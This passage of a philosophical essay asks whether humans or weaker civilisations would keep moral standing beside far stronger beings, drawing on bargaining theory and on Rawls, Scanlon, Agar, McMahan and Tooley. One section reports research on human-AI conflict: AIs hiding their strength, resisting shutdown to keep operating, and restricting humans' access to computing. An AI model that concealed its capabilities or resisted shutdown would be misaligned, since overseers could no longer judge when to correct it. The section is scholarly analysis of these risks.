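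Repeated dealings don't necessarily solve the problem either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Strategies such as cooperating until the other side cheats don't protect them, because the first betrayal is fatal. A sheriff could enforce the peace, but states have no equivalent, and a civilisation alone with a much stronger one may not have one either.

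### Slow rises and cheap wars

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts of power make this kind of bargaining fail. To avoid war, a side that is only "temporarily weak" must give its rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting. It can hand over everything there is to divide today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in the future than it could then win by force. If power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting, no credible offer is large enough.

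For very patient states, Powell's condition for war is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the share of the benefits that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half, no rise is large enough. So when d is a fifth, a people whose chance of winning jumps from 10 to 50 per cent is in danger, but one that makes the same gain at 2 points per period over 20 periods is not, because it can keep making concessions to its rival as it grows stronger.

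This is good news for young civilisations only if conquering them would destroy enough of the benefits. If war destroys less than about 2 per cent of the benefits, even a rise of 2 points per period meets the condition. A civilisation with starships could probably subdue a planet of farmers without damaging much that it wanted.

Slow growth also helps the weak only if they have something to give the strong. In the comparison of restraint and suppression, the weak gave nothing until they reached parity. If they could give the strong party 0.3 per period while they grew, restraint would be worth about 18.2 to that party, and suppression would be the better choice only if carrying it out reduced the strong party's payoff by less than about 1.8. The weak would then be giving up nearly a third of what exploitation would have taken from them.

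Powell describes a second route to war that doesn't require a shift in power. A state has to keep spending to guard against a rival, so it may prefer the one-time expense of defeating it. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and he raised the possibility of starting a war at the best available moment. An agent that has to guard against a growing people would likewise keep using resources to do so, even if that people never attacked.

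Preventive motives for war are common in history, but they rarely seem sufficient on their own. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared what Russia would do with its growing strength, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise to be less assertive in the Balkans. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

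A rising state can sometimes protect itself by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the temptation to attack. But this remedy keeps the weak from becoming strong. A people that stays safe by never becoming a peer gives up the prospect that, on the trajectory view, gives it moral standing.

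### Do people protect those they fear?

Fear of what the weak could become might also protect them through moral feeling, not only through calculation by the strong. The online post *On safety of being a moral patient of ASI* (artificial superintelligence) conjectures that people grant moral standing to beings they perceive as potential threats. It suggests that pet owners may refrain from torturing their animals partly out of an unconscious fear of revenge, and that empathy fades when people feel they can act with impunity. On this view, an AI with human-like moral feelings would care about humans only while it saw them as a possible danger. The post describes this as an unsafe way to control a superior intelligence.

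A critic replied that the history of Native Americans contradicts the conjecture. Native Americans threatened the people who created the reservations, yet those people did not treat them as having moral standing. Modern Americans do, although the threat has gone. The author answered that a potential threat is enough, since Native Americans are now part of American society and could become dangerous if mistreated badly enough. Infants threaten nobody, but the author suggested that the danger in their case comes from adults whose parental instincts would make them act if they saw infants being mistreated.

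These answers save the conjecture by making it almost impossible to refute, because nearly every being that people protect either belongs to a society that could turn violent or has somebody who would be angry on its behalf. The infant's case is an example of Christopher Morris's borrowed standing, in which the powerful protect those whom other powerful people love. It doesn't support the idea that people protect the infant because they fear it or the adult it will become.

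Research on animals also counts against the conjecture. *Animal Images Database* summarises work by Piazza and colleagues, which found that the more harmful people think an animal is, the less they think it deserves rights and protection, whatever they think of its intelligence or sensitivity. People may negotiate with a dangerous neighbour and keep their agreements with it because it has leverage, but they won't necessarily care about it for its own sake, and fear may make them less likely to.

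### When AI is the rising party

Humans can still switch off most AI systems, but the systems are getting more capable, which puts humans in the position of the declining state. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2026) applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. He argues that the usual causes of war are especially likely to be present between such systems and humans.

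Goldstein's first concern is information. He thinks humans and AIs would often disagree about their chances of winning a war. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize, each expects to get 0.56 of the original prize by fighting, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. Test scores are a poor guide to who would win, there has been no such war to learn from, and AIs may analyse evidence differently from humans. Many humans may also refuse to believe that an AI could be anything but docile, and so be almost certain that they would win.

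The commitment problem comes from how fast AI improves. Goldstein points out that more data and computing power predictably improve AI systems, that new abilities can appear suddenly, and that AIs can help build better AIs. Bargaining works worst when power shifts suddenly. The most important subjects for a bargain would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off-switch gives up power, and humans who let an AI improve itself give it power, so any compromise on either point changes how strong each side is in the next negotiation.

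Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AIs may have no cities, territory or civilians. He proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, encouraging trade between humans and AIs, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory.

These reasons to expect trouble don't show how often it would occur. In a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a defender of the opposite view pointed out that social scientists generally think well-informed parties who can negotiate lose more and risk more by going to war than by trading. Goldstein starts from the same view, and his case depends on the parties being badly informed or unable to trust each other. His analysis also doesn't cover cases where one side is so much stronger that it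 loses almost nothing by fighting, which is why he says that models of strategic conflict don't apply to humans stepping on anthills. A commenter on the online introduction to *Will AI and humanity go to war?* similarly wrote that negotiating with humans would be a small part of the ants' survival problem.

Saklakov (2026) concludes in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that no stable peace exists if an AI would lose nothing by trying to take over and both sides know this, because rational humans would shut it down first or the AI would act before they could. Peace is possible only if fighting would leave the AI worse off. Saklakov assumes that an attempted takeover always succeeds and that the only options are cooperation and confrontation. Fearon's states can also divide what they are fighting over, so Saklakov's result may exaggerate how often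 conflict is unavoidable.

Humans' and AI's fears of each other can also reinforce one another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that AI will gain power over them and AI expects humans to try to shut it down. An AI in that position has a reason to look weaker than it is. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, adds that this holds even for an AI that means humans well, if it values continuing to operate. If AI hid its strength, humans could no longer tell when to act.

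Uncertainty can occasionally prevent war, however. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive advantage from AI against its rivals. It concludes that this would be difficult if the rivals were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them. If they had real doubts, modest reassurances might dissuade them from starting a preventive war.

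Humans can also influence what their rival will want, which Germany could not do in 1914. In Fearon's account, a rising state breaks its promises because it has no reason to keep them once it is stronger. AI systems would have a reason if developers could reliably build them to go on caring about human interests as they grew stronger. Without that assurance, the prospect of AI's future power gives humans a motive to treat AI systems well in the hope of a reward, but also a motive to stop their rise. Nobody knows whether a future AI would repay kindness to its predecessors, so a purely self-interested human planner would probably give more weight to stopping them.

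Once AI has overtaken humans, humans become the weaker party and must hope to benefit from their own prospects. These are much less certain than those of the young civilisation in the example. If the weak might never rise, a stronger party may be able to exploit them for ever. When parity is 20 periods away, restraint then beats exploitation only if the weak are at least 93 per cent likely to rise, even if restraint is certain to be rewarded. A superintelligence might also take human prospects seriously because humans who had built one powerful AI could build a rival to it. But it could remove that danger by controlling their access to advanced computers, which would probably take it very little effort and need not involve killing anyone.

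## Would agreement among equals still include humans if far more capable beings existed?

In a bargain, each side's strength affects what it can demand. Contractualists think an agreement shows what is right only if nobody could use their strength to demand more. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) illustrates the difference with a case from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and each can hear the other. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence to both playing at once. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

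Rawls replies that "clearly something has gone wrong", because not minding noise gives Matthew no better claim to the evenings. The calculation starts from what would happen without a deal, and nobody has shown that this starting point is fair. He concludes that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

### The veil of ignorance

Rawls instead imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but not their own class, intelligence, strength, values or generation. Someone who might turn out to be weak has a reason to reject rules that let the strong take what they like. Since nobody can tell which rules would favour them, they can't gain by holding out for better terms. Everyone finds the same arguments convincing, so one person picked at random could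 choose for everyone.

Because the veil hides intelligence, it could also hide whether someone is a human or a superintelligence. A party that might be human has a reason to protect humans, but the strength of that reason depends on how the party handles uncertainty. Suppose a society contains 1,000 humans and 999,000 digital minds, and a policy would take 100 units of welfare from each human and give 1 unit to each digital mind. A party with an equal chance of being anyone would expect to gain 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 100, or about 0.9 units, so it would support the policy even if the loss ruined the humans. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls's parties, which don't weigh these odds, secure equal basic liberties first, then allow inequalities only if these benefit the worst off. They would reject the policy if it left the humans worst off,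 however many digital minds there were.

Power still has a role in Rawls's theory. His parties know that their society is in the "circumstances of justice", which he takes largely from Hume. These include a rough similarity of powers, so that no one can dominate everyone else. A society that included a superintelligence might not meet this condition, which Martha Nussbaum criticises Rawls for keeping. But when Rawls asks which beings justice protects, his answer doesn't mention power.

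### A minimum with no upper limit

Rawls gives that answer in section 77 of the book. He says justice protects "moral persons", beings with the two moral powers that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar apply to AI systems. The first is the capacity for a conception of the good, which a plan of life expresses. The second is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is an effective desire to act on fair principles.

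Rawls argues that people can have equal rights even though they have these capacities to different degrees. He says equality needs only a "range property", which everything within certain limits has equally. His example is being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre is. In the same way, someone with an exceptional sense of justice may make a better judge, but has no greater claim to basic liberties than anyone else above the minimum.

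Rawls sets only a minimum for the two capacities, with no upper limit like a circle's edge, so a superintelligence that had both would be a moral person like any other, however far it surpassed humans. Rawls suggests that people expect ability to affect rights because they are thinking of theories that maximise something, such as satisfaction. On those theories, a more capable being may deserve more because it can produce or enjoy more. His own theory doesn't maximise anything, so it gives no reason to look for such differences.

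Rawls sets the minimum capacity for moral personality low and believes almost everyone meets it. He treats meeting it as sufficient for equal justice and leaves open whether it is necessary. He also defines the capacity as "a potentiality that is ordinarily realized in due course", so infants qualify. This is potential in the own-development sense, for moral personality rather than power, and adult humans have already realised it.

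He admits that he has proved little of this. He says that people who permanently lack the capacity "may present a difficulty", and that none of his account is "literally argument", only a natural way to complete the theory. Section 77 therefore does not prove that humans and superintelligences would be equals.

### Scanlon on who can demand a justification

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) does without the veil. People know who they are, and they look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject if everyone wanted rules that others could accept too. *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* (Elmore, 2021) explains that Scanlon thinks we can wrong a being only if it makes sense to justify ourselves to it. Such a being has "judgment-sensitive attitudes", which include beliefs, intentions, hopes and fears that we can sensibly ask it to give reasons for. The capacity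 to feel pain isn't enough. Tormenting an animal is wrong in a broad sense, because pain is bad, but on the view Scanlon prefers it does not wrong the animal.

This test does not depend on strength. A human could object to any principle that let a superintelligence kill people for its own convenience, and a superintelligence that accepted Scanlon's theory would need a good answer. The human would not have to follow all of the superintelligence's reasoning. Elmore cites Matthew Talbert's observation that Scanlon's theory already idealises everyone, since it concerns what people could reasonably reject if they thought carefully enough, whether or not they do.

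Scanlon appoints a trustee to judge principles on behalf of humans who cannot reason. He includes infants because they normally develop the capacity later, and severely disabled people because they have human parents. He accepts that his theory could give animals trustees too, but does not adopt the idea. Elmore objects that if having human parents is enough, whatever the individual's own capacities, Scanlon is guilty of speciesism, a prejudice in favour of one's own species.

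The objection matters if humans are the weaker party. Scanlon's trustees represent the relatives of those who already qualify. If a superintelligence decided that humans could not really give and assess reasons, humans would not qualify for a trustee either, because their parents are not superintelligent.

### The Kantian version

Kantians reach a similar result by way of autonomy. They hold that beings who can make moral laws for themselves and one another are ends in themselves, and that no one may treat them as mere tools. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2018) adds a second sense in which a being can be an end in itself, which is that things can go well or badly for it. All sentient animals are ends in this second sense, and humans are ends in both. Kant held that people have duties to be kind to animals but owe these duties to themselves. In her *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*,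 Korsgaard calls one part of his reasoning incoherent, the claim that these duties exist because cruelty to animals makes people crueller to one another.

Ordinary adults therefore already meet the standards of Rawls, Scanlon and Kant. A superintelligence that accepted any of these theories would owe these adults respect even if it knew they would never become more powerful, so the trajectory view would add nothing to their claim.

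A superintelligence might not accept such a theory. Rawls argues that people with no sense of justice are incapable of friendship, mutual trust and resentment, and so lack part of what he calls humanity. He adds that this is not a reason for them to act justly. A superintelligence seems to have no reason to mind lacking humanity. Rawls also suggests that evolution favours a sense of justice in long-lived animals that depend on one another in stable groups, but a superintelligence need not have evolved in this way.

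### Could there be a status above persons?

Equal status for everyone above the minimum threshold also depends on there being no second, higher threshold. Allen Buchanan defended this assumption in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He argued that if technology greatly improved someone's practical reasoning, the result would presumably be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher status, since people already differ widely in such abilities without differing in status. He warned that being unable to imagine a higher threshold doesn't make the idea incoherent, but he would not accept one until someone explained what it would be like. *Still unconvinced, but still tentative* (Buchanan 2012) maintained this position against David DeGrazia, who had argued that anyone who ranks persons above animals should also accept a higher status for sufficiently enhanced "post-persons".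 DeGrazia himself tentatively preferred to drop levels of moral status altogether.

The philosopher Thomas Douglas distinguishes two kinds of threshold that would both explain why existing people have equal status. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in ability affects status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary in ability but get the same lessons, while a much better speaker goes into the advanced class. All of humanity might be in the intermediate class, so we can't tell from the equality of existing people which kind of threshold personhood is.

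McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose mental capacities exceed those of humans by more than humans exceed the highest animals. He points out that few people think humans are literally inviolable, since most would accept killing one innocent person if this were the only way to save enough others from being killed. If "enough" means about a thousand ordinary people, McMahan finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could be permissible to save 900 supra-persons, whereas killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

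Under these numbers, humans would keep nearly all their present protection. The numbers are also weak evidence of a difference in status. McMahan assumes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being, so each would lose more by dying. That could explain the numbers even if humans and supra-persons had the same status.

McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in existing abilities. But self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged as simpler animal capacities improved, so further improvement could produce other new capacities. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that many philosophers think humans lack, or might experience another being's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan says that a single threshold with humans above it and all animals below is "too congenial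 to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing. His suspicion of the single threshold is reasonable, but the fact that it suits humans doesn't show that it is false.

Agar's argument for higher moral statuses starts from three levels that many philosophers already recognise, with rocks having no status, sentient animals some, and persons more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no obvious upper limit, so he finds it unlikely that the vast range of possible ability above humans contains no further status. He argues that humans can't describe the standard for a higher status, because anyone who properly understood the reasoning it requires would already meet it. In his view, they should defer to sincere beings with greater abilities, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one. Agar compares his argument to the case for life on other planets,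 which extrapolates from one inhabited planet, while his extrapolates from three statuses.

The comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is. There are only two steps between the three statuses, and each adds something people can name. The step from rocks to sheep adds sentience, and the step from sheep to persons adds the ability to reason and be accountable. Those two steps are little evidence for a third, above persons, that adds something nobody can name. Deferring to experts is also risky when they would benefit from their own verdict, since many people have sincerely believed that they ranked above their neighbours.

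### What a higher status would permit

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans as humans deserve, and still expects humans to suffer. People accept that a disaster may justify sacrificing a few persons to save a great many. They allow lethal medical experiments on monkeys but not on persons, however useful the results. Agar calls a chance to gain a large benefit through such a sacrifice a "supreme opportunity", and expects these chances to be much more common than disasters.

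Whether post-persons could use humans for such purposes depends on why persons are protected from such use now. Persons would keep this protection after post-persons arrived if they have it because they can reason, but would lose it if they have it because nobody involved has a higher status. Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits other practices people already accept, such as feeding carrots to rabbits and experimenting on monkeys to treat human diseases. Post-persons descended from humans might find humans ideal subjects for research into post-persons' illnesses. Agar does not expect post-persons to share the benefits fairly, since doctors would not treat a monkey for Parkinson's disease before a human patient, even though monkeys were used in the research.

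He concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the claim that they are possible but disputes that conclusion.

Agar's explanation oddly implies that a person would lose a basic protection because somebody else had come into existence, although nothing about the person had changed. Buchanan made a similar complaint about theories that tie rights to bargaining power. A second problem is that Agar's evidence consists of what people find acceptable to do to animals. If much of that is wrong, the evidence describes how the strong behave without showing that they are entitled to behave that way.

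### Counting for more and gaining more

Even if no being can have a higher moral status than a person, some might still have stronger claims. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) distinguish "super-patients", which have superhuman moral status, from "super-beneficiaries", which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

In Shelly Kagan's view, the weight of an interest depends on its strength and on the status of the being that has it. One simple version multiplies the two. Suppose a human has a status of 1 and a super-patient has a status of 10. A pain of strength 5 then counts for 5 in the human and 50 in the super-patient, even though it hurts them equally. The same pain would also count for 5 in a super-beneficiary with a status of 1. But if a unit of resources adds 1 to the human's well-being and 100 to the super-beneficiary's,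 the super-beneficiary has a far stronger claim to that unit.

Super-beneficiaries are less controversial because they need not have higher moral status than humans. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people, live on much less and feel pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. They could also copy themselves quickly, which would strengthen their collective claim. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, a total of 120 months of life.

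Even if humans meet the threshold for moral status, nearly everything should go to the digital minds if morality requires sending resources wherever they do the most good. Rawls would reject that requirement. He rejects even the milder idea that society should contribute in the same proportion to the best life each person is capable of, partly because it would give more capable people stronger claims.

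But treating everyone equally could also harm humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if fast-copying digital minds shared in an equal basic income, each payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to survive. If each digital mind had a vote, they could change the tax and property laws. Humans might therefore need special privileges or limits on copying. Shulman and Bostrom note that people would probably accept limits on their own reproduction if they could produce a baby every few minutes.

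They also describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. For someone who cares only about total well-being, this is almost as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90 per cent as desirable as having everything themselves, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. So humans could have a weak claim to resources and still live very well, if stronger beings were willing to give up a ten-thousandth of the total.

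Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, considers three ways a being might deserve priority over humans. One is to have much more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. He notes that people don't usually give extra moral weight to those who feel more joy and suffering than others, so such a being might only be our equal. Another is to have a valuable property that humans cannot conceive of, just as a sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency. People who think moral standing has only one basis can dismiss this possibility, but those who think it has several have no clear reason to believe that humans possess them all.

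Finally, it might be impossible to count persons. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI that can split into a hundred copies and later merge some of them. A society that gave every person equal weight would have to decide whether this was one person, a hundred or something in between, and there might be no right answer. This is a particular problem for contractualism, because an agreement among equals requires settling who the parties are.

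### The argument from animals

Most people think that humans may kill animals for reasons that would never justify killing a person. They usually defend this view by pointing to superior human capacities, such as self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons. A superintelligence might surpass humans in these capacities by at least as much as humans surpass animals, so it could apparently use the same argument to justify killing humans. McMahan notes that people in the United States slaughter billions of animals a year for the extra pleasure of eating meat, which he considers trivial. By that standard, a similarly trivial benefit to a superintelligence would be enough to justify killing humans.

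A defender of the threshold can answer that humans rank above animals because they can give and assess justifications, which animals cannot do at all, and not because they have more of some shared ability. A contractualist has a reason to draw the line there, since it picks out the beings to whom it makes sense to offer a justification. But accountability also seems to come in degrees. A dog can learn not to bite visitors, and its owner will hold it to that. To a being that always reasoned impartially, human accountability might look much like the dog's. Humans would still differ from the dog in being able to argue that a rule is unfair.

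The threshold is harder to defend for humans whose capacities are no greater than a chimpanzee's. Most people would accept killing a chimpanzee for its organs to save a human life, but nobody would accept killing such a person. McMahan thinks no one has shown how to reconcile the two judgements.

One possible argument is that people may favour their own species, as they favour their own families. This doesn't appeal to ability, so it doesn't imply that abler beings rank higher. But a superintelligence could also favour its own kind. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people have used similar arguments to justify racial oppression, and that an AI adviser or assistant might be socially closer to someone than a human stranger on another continent. Partiality usually justifies, at most, extra help for one's own side. A state may spend more on its citizens than on foreigners, but it may not kill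 foreigners for food. If a superintelligence observed this limit, humans would get little help from it but would be safe from attack. The limit would also rule out much of what humans do to animals.

The remaining option is to abandon rank and give equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. People could still save a human before a mouse if the human had more to lose. Literary Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle* argues that an elephant may have more at stake than an ant because it can suffer more intensely and for longer, but that its interests don't matter more simply because they are an elephant's. On this view, no being could be a super-patient, but a super-beneficiary would still have more at stake than a human.

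The article also describes an "equal weight view", which judges each life only by the standards of its own species. On that view, the best human life would be as good as the best life of a superintelligence. The best ant life would also be as good as the best human life, which few people are likely to accept.

Human behaviour towards animals fits none of these principles well. Elmore observes that people love dogs but eat pigs, although pigs may be at least as intelligent. Affection, habit and convenience seem to matter more than any theory of moral status. A superintelligence might likewise hold a theory that protects humans but fail to act on it.

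If there were a higher threshold after all, the trajectory view would become relevant again, because humans below it could argue that enhancement might one day take them across. Rawls's treatment of infants would not help them, since it covers only potential that beings ordinarily realise in due course, and humans do not ordinarily grow into supra-persons. They would be like Agar's sheep, which could become a person only if somebody chose to modify it.

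## Is the potential to become a peer a sound basis for moral standing?

Most philosophical writing on potential comes from debates over abortion and infancy, which concern the potential to become a person rather than a peer. But the trajectory view relies on the same inference from what a being could become to what others owe it now, so objections to that inference apply to it too.

### The potential president

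The philosopher Eberl sets out the usual argument from potential. Persons have great moral value, and therefore basic rights, including a right to life. Human embryos and fetuses have the potential to become persons. So they already have the same value and rights.

The standard reply is that someone who may qualify for a right later does not have it yet. Joel Feinberg's example is a potential president of the United States, who has no claim to command the armed forces. In Eberl's version, Barack Obama could not send troops to Afghanistan when he was a boy in Hawaii. Some critics reject the comparison, and becoming president does differ from growing up, since most potential presidents never win an election. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from childhood itself, in which a small child is a potential adult but does not have an adult's right to own property.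 By the same reasoning, humans who might one day match a superintelligence would not yet have the claims of its peers.

Defenders of the argument can answer that an infant already has the capacity to develop reason, and that this present capacity gives it a present right. This avoids the logical mistake of deriving a present right from a future one, but they still have to explain why the capacity to acquire reason should matter as much as reason itself.

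People do give weight to potential elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions scholarships for children who could become great musicians. It also suggests that a society would wrong its children if it did nothing to prepare them to vote, although it owes dogs no such preparation. In both examples, potential affects what help someone should get but not whether they have moral standing, since a child with no musical talent has as much standing as a gifted one.

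Infants with a fatal disease are a more direct test. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued in 1999 that a fetus that will die before birth, from whatever cause, lacks the relevant potential. By the same reasoning, an infant who will die within a year lacks the potential to become an adult. Yet hardly anyone thinks such an infant matters less than a healthy one, or that people may treat it as they treat a dog of similar abilities. The prospect of growing up therefore can't be the whole reason people protect infants so firmly.

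Some opponents of abortion base their case on what the fetus already is rather than on its potential. An article in the online journal Public Discourse argues that a fetus is an actual person from the start because it is a human being. This argument doesn't support the trajectory view.

### Losing a valuable future

Don Marquis also thought that the future matters, but he avoided the step that Feinberg attacked. In *Why Abortion is Immoral*, Marquis (1989) assumes that it is wrong to kill people like his readers and asks why. He answers that killing takes from its victims all the experiences, projects and enjoyments that would have made up their future. Infants and most fetuses have such a future, so he concludes that killing them is seriously wrong too.

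Marquis says he is describing a harm, not inferring the rights of potential persons from the rights of persons. He compares his argument to the case against cruelty to animals. Hurting a person is wrong because it causes suffering. Hurting an animal also causes suffering, so it is wrong for the same reason, whether or not the animal is a potential person.

If this is right, humans do not need to be on course to become peers of a superintelligence to have moral standing. A person's next thirty years may contain friendships, work and pleasure whether or not humanity ever catches up. The loss of those years would be just as real for a farmer whose civilisation was never going to leave its planet.

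Marquis accepts that killing members of another intelligent species would be wrong if they had futures like ours. He leaves open whether some animals have such futures, because he has no account of exactly what makes a human future valuable. A superintelligence might use that gap to argue that human futures lack whatever makes its own valuable. It would then have to explain why the loss doesn't matter to the humans who suffer it. The argument also covers only killing, so it would not rule out keeping humans in comfortable captivity. Marquis treats a valuable future as a sufficient reason against killing, but he allows that killing someone without such a future may be wrong for other reasons.

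A good future may also matter little to the being that would have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an objection by Peter McInerney, who argued that a fetus has too little psychological connection to the later person for the loss of its future to count as Marquis supposes. Jeff McMahan developed a general account of this kind in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), in which a being's "time-relative interest" in its future depends on how good that future would be and how closely the being is connected to its later self through memories, intentions and character.

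Suppose a newborn has a future worth 80 and an adult has one worth 40. If the newborn's connection to its later self is 0.1 and the adult's is 0.9, multiplying gives time-relative interests of 8 and 36. The newborn would lose more by dying, but the adult has more reason to care about dying now. (McMahan does not propose exact numbers. He also thinks that once a being is a person, killing it is equally wrong however much it stands to lose.)

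This is a problem for the trajectory view, because the further a being is from becoming a peer, the weaker the claim of its own that this prospect gives it. A sheep that woke up with a human mind would share almost no plans or beliefs with the animal it had been, so the sheep has very little interest now in living that life. A human who could be rebuilt as a superintelligence might be in a similar position. And if a civilisation needs ten thousand years to become powerful, its present farmers have no time-relative interest in that power, because none of them will be alive then.

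### Tooley's kitten

*Abortion and Infanticide* (Tooley, 1972), the best-known attack on potential as a basis for moral standing, argues against the "potentiality principle". This principle holds that any organism that will acquire the property that gives adults a right to life, in the normal course of its development, already has the same right.

Tooley imagines a chemical that makes a kitten grow up with a brain like a human's. The resulting cat could think and use language, so it would have the same right to life as a human adult. But he thinks it would not be seriously wrong to decline to inject an ordinary kitten, or even to kill it instead. The discovery of the chemical would not make killing kittens any worse.

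Tooley then supposes that someone injects a kitten by accident. Someone else stops the process before the kitten's mind changes, either with a neutralising chemical or by killing the kitten. Tooley argues that if it was not seriously wrong to withhold the injection, it cannot be seriously wrong to stop its effects. Since the injected kitten has the same potential as a human fetus or newborn, he concludes that potential cannot give any of them a right to life.

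The last stage depends on what Tooley calls the moral symmetry principle. Under this principle, stopping a process is no worse than deliberately not starting it, provided the motives are the same, stopping it takes very little effort, and the process has only one outcome that matters morally. He supports it with the case of Jones, who wants Smith dead. Jones might shoot Smith, or might notice a bomb near Smith and happily say nothing. Tooley sees no significant moral difference between the two.

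The symmetry principle looks wrong in some cases. Someone who dislikes a stranger does nothing seriously wrong by not sending her a cheque. Intercepting someone else's cheque to her is theft, even if it is just as easy and the motive is the same dislike, because she has a claim to that cheque. A defender of potential can argue that the injected kitten likewise has a claim to the future it now stands to lose. Tooley needs to show that it has no such claim, but the symmetry principle seems to assume this.

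The principle also leads Tooley to conclude that newborn babies have no serious right to life, because he holds that only a being that understands itself as a continuing subject of experiences has one. Many people regard this conclusion as a refutation of his theory.

These objections don't defeat the first part of Tooley's argument, which is the part that matters for uplift. Before the injection, the kitten could become a person only if somebody chose to make it one, and that possibility doesn't seem to give it any claim. The kitten may still have moral standing for other reasons. Tooley thinks that torturing a kitten for an hour is seriously wrong, and that the kitten may have a right not to be tortured. Such a right would come from what the kitten can already feel.

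### Development from within

The obvious way to repair the argument is to count only development that comes from within. In *Does the Potentiality Argument Prove Too Much?*, Vallicella answers the charge that everything is a potential person by separating real potentiality from the mere logical possibility of transformation. An acorn has the potential to become an oak, but a stone can't become a statue by itself. On this view, the infant is a potential person and the kitten isn't, because only the infant's development into a person would come from within.

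But infants need years of feeding and protection, and they learn to speak and reason from other people. If needing any outside help ruled out potential, no infant would have it. The repair therefore works only if nurture counts as part of a being's own development and the chemical counts as interference.

That line is hard to draw. One suggestion is that nurture only helps an infant use what is already there, but the chemical also works on a brain the kitten already has. Another is to count whatever help is normal for that kind of being, as Rawls's treatment of infants suggests, but then a kitten's standing would depend on custom. If every household gave its kittens the injection, an uninjected kitten would have the potential it lacks today, although the kitten itself would be no different.

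Timmerman and Fischer (2019), in *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, argue that genes are an arbitrary basis for deciding who has the potential to become a person. They compare two babies with the same severe cognitive disability, one caused by a genetic defect and the other by something that went wrong during development. If potential depends on genes, only the second baby ever had the potential to become a person. But a child born with cataracts has the potential to see, even if the cataracts are genetic, because surgeons can remove them. Gene editing may one day correct the first baby's defect too.

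Civilisations are harder still to classify. Almost every society that can write learned how from another society, directly or indirectly, and Europeans got their numerals from India by way of the Arab world. A people that would become powerful only through trade with its neighbours has presumably still developed from within. The case is less clear if the neighbour is a far older civilisation that leaves a physics textbook on the planet, sends teachers, or redesigns the inhabitants' brains. The textbook looks like education and the redesign looks like uplift, but there is no obvious point at which one becomes the other. On the trajectory view, this distinction determines whether the people have any standing, not just how much credit they deserve for their rise.

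### Incompletely realised capacities

Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum proposed in 2014 that infants already have a rudimentary form of the capacities that matter, so their moral standing doesn't have to depend on their future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea by comparing infants to beginners at the piano. A beginner who picks out single notes under a teacher's guidance is already doing an incomplete version of what pianists do, rather than just playing badly, because student and teacher are both aiming at mastery. Likewise, a baby who takes turns smiling with a parent is following a rule, and so practising an incomplete form of reasoning.

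Jaworska and Tannenbaum extend this to many people who will never be able to reason fully. On their view, a carer should want such a person to flourish, and a flourishing human life includes sophisticated thought. Even if the carer can't achieve that goal, they can use it as a standard for choosing the next best thing. A dog can flourish completely without sophisticated thought, so its owner has no reason to raise it by that standard. This would explain why a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar abilities, though it may not give the baby an adult's full status.

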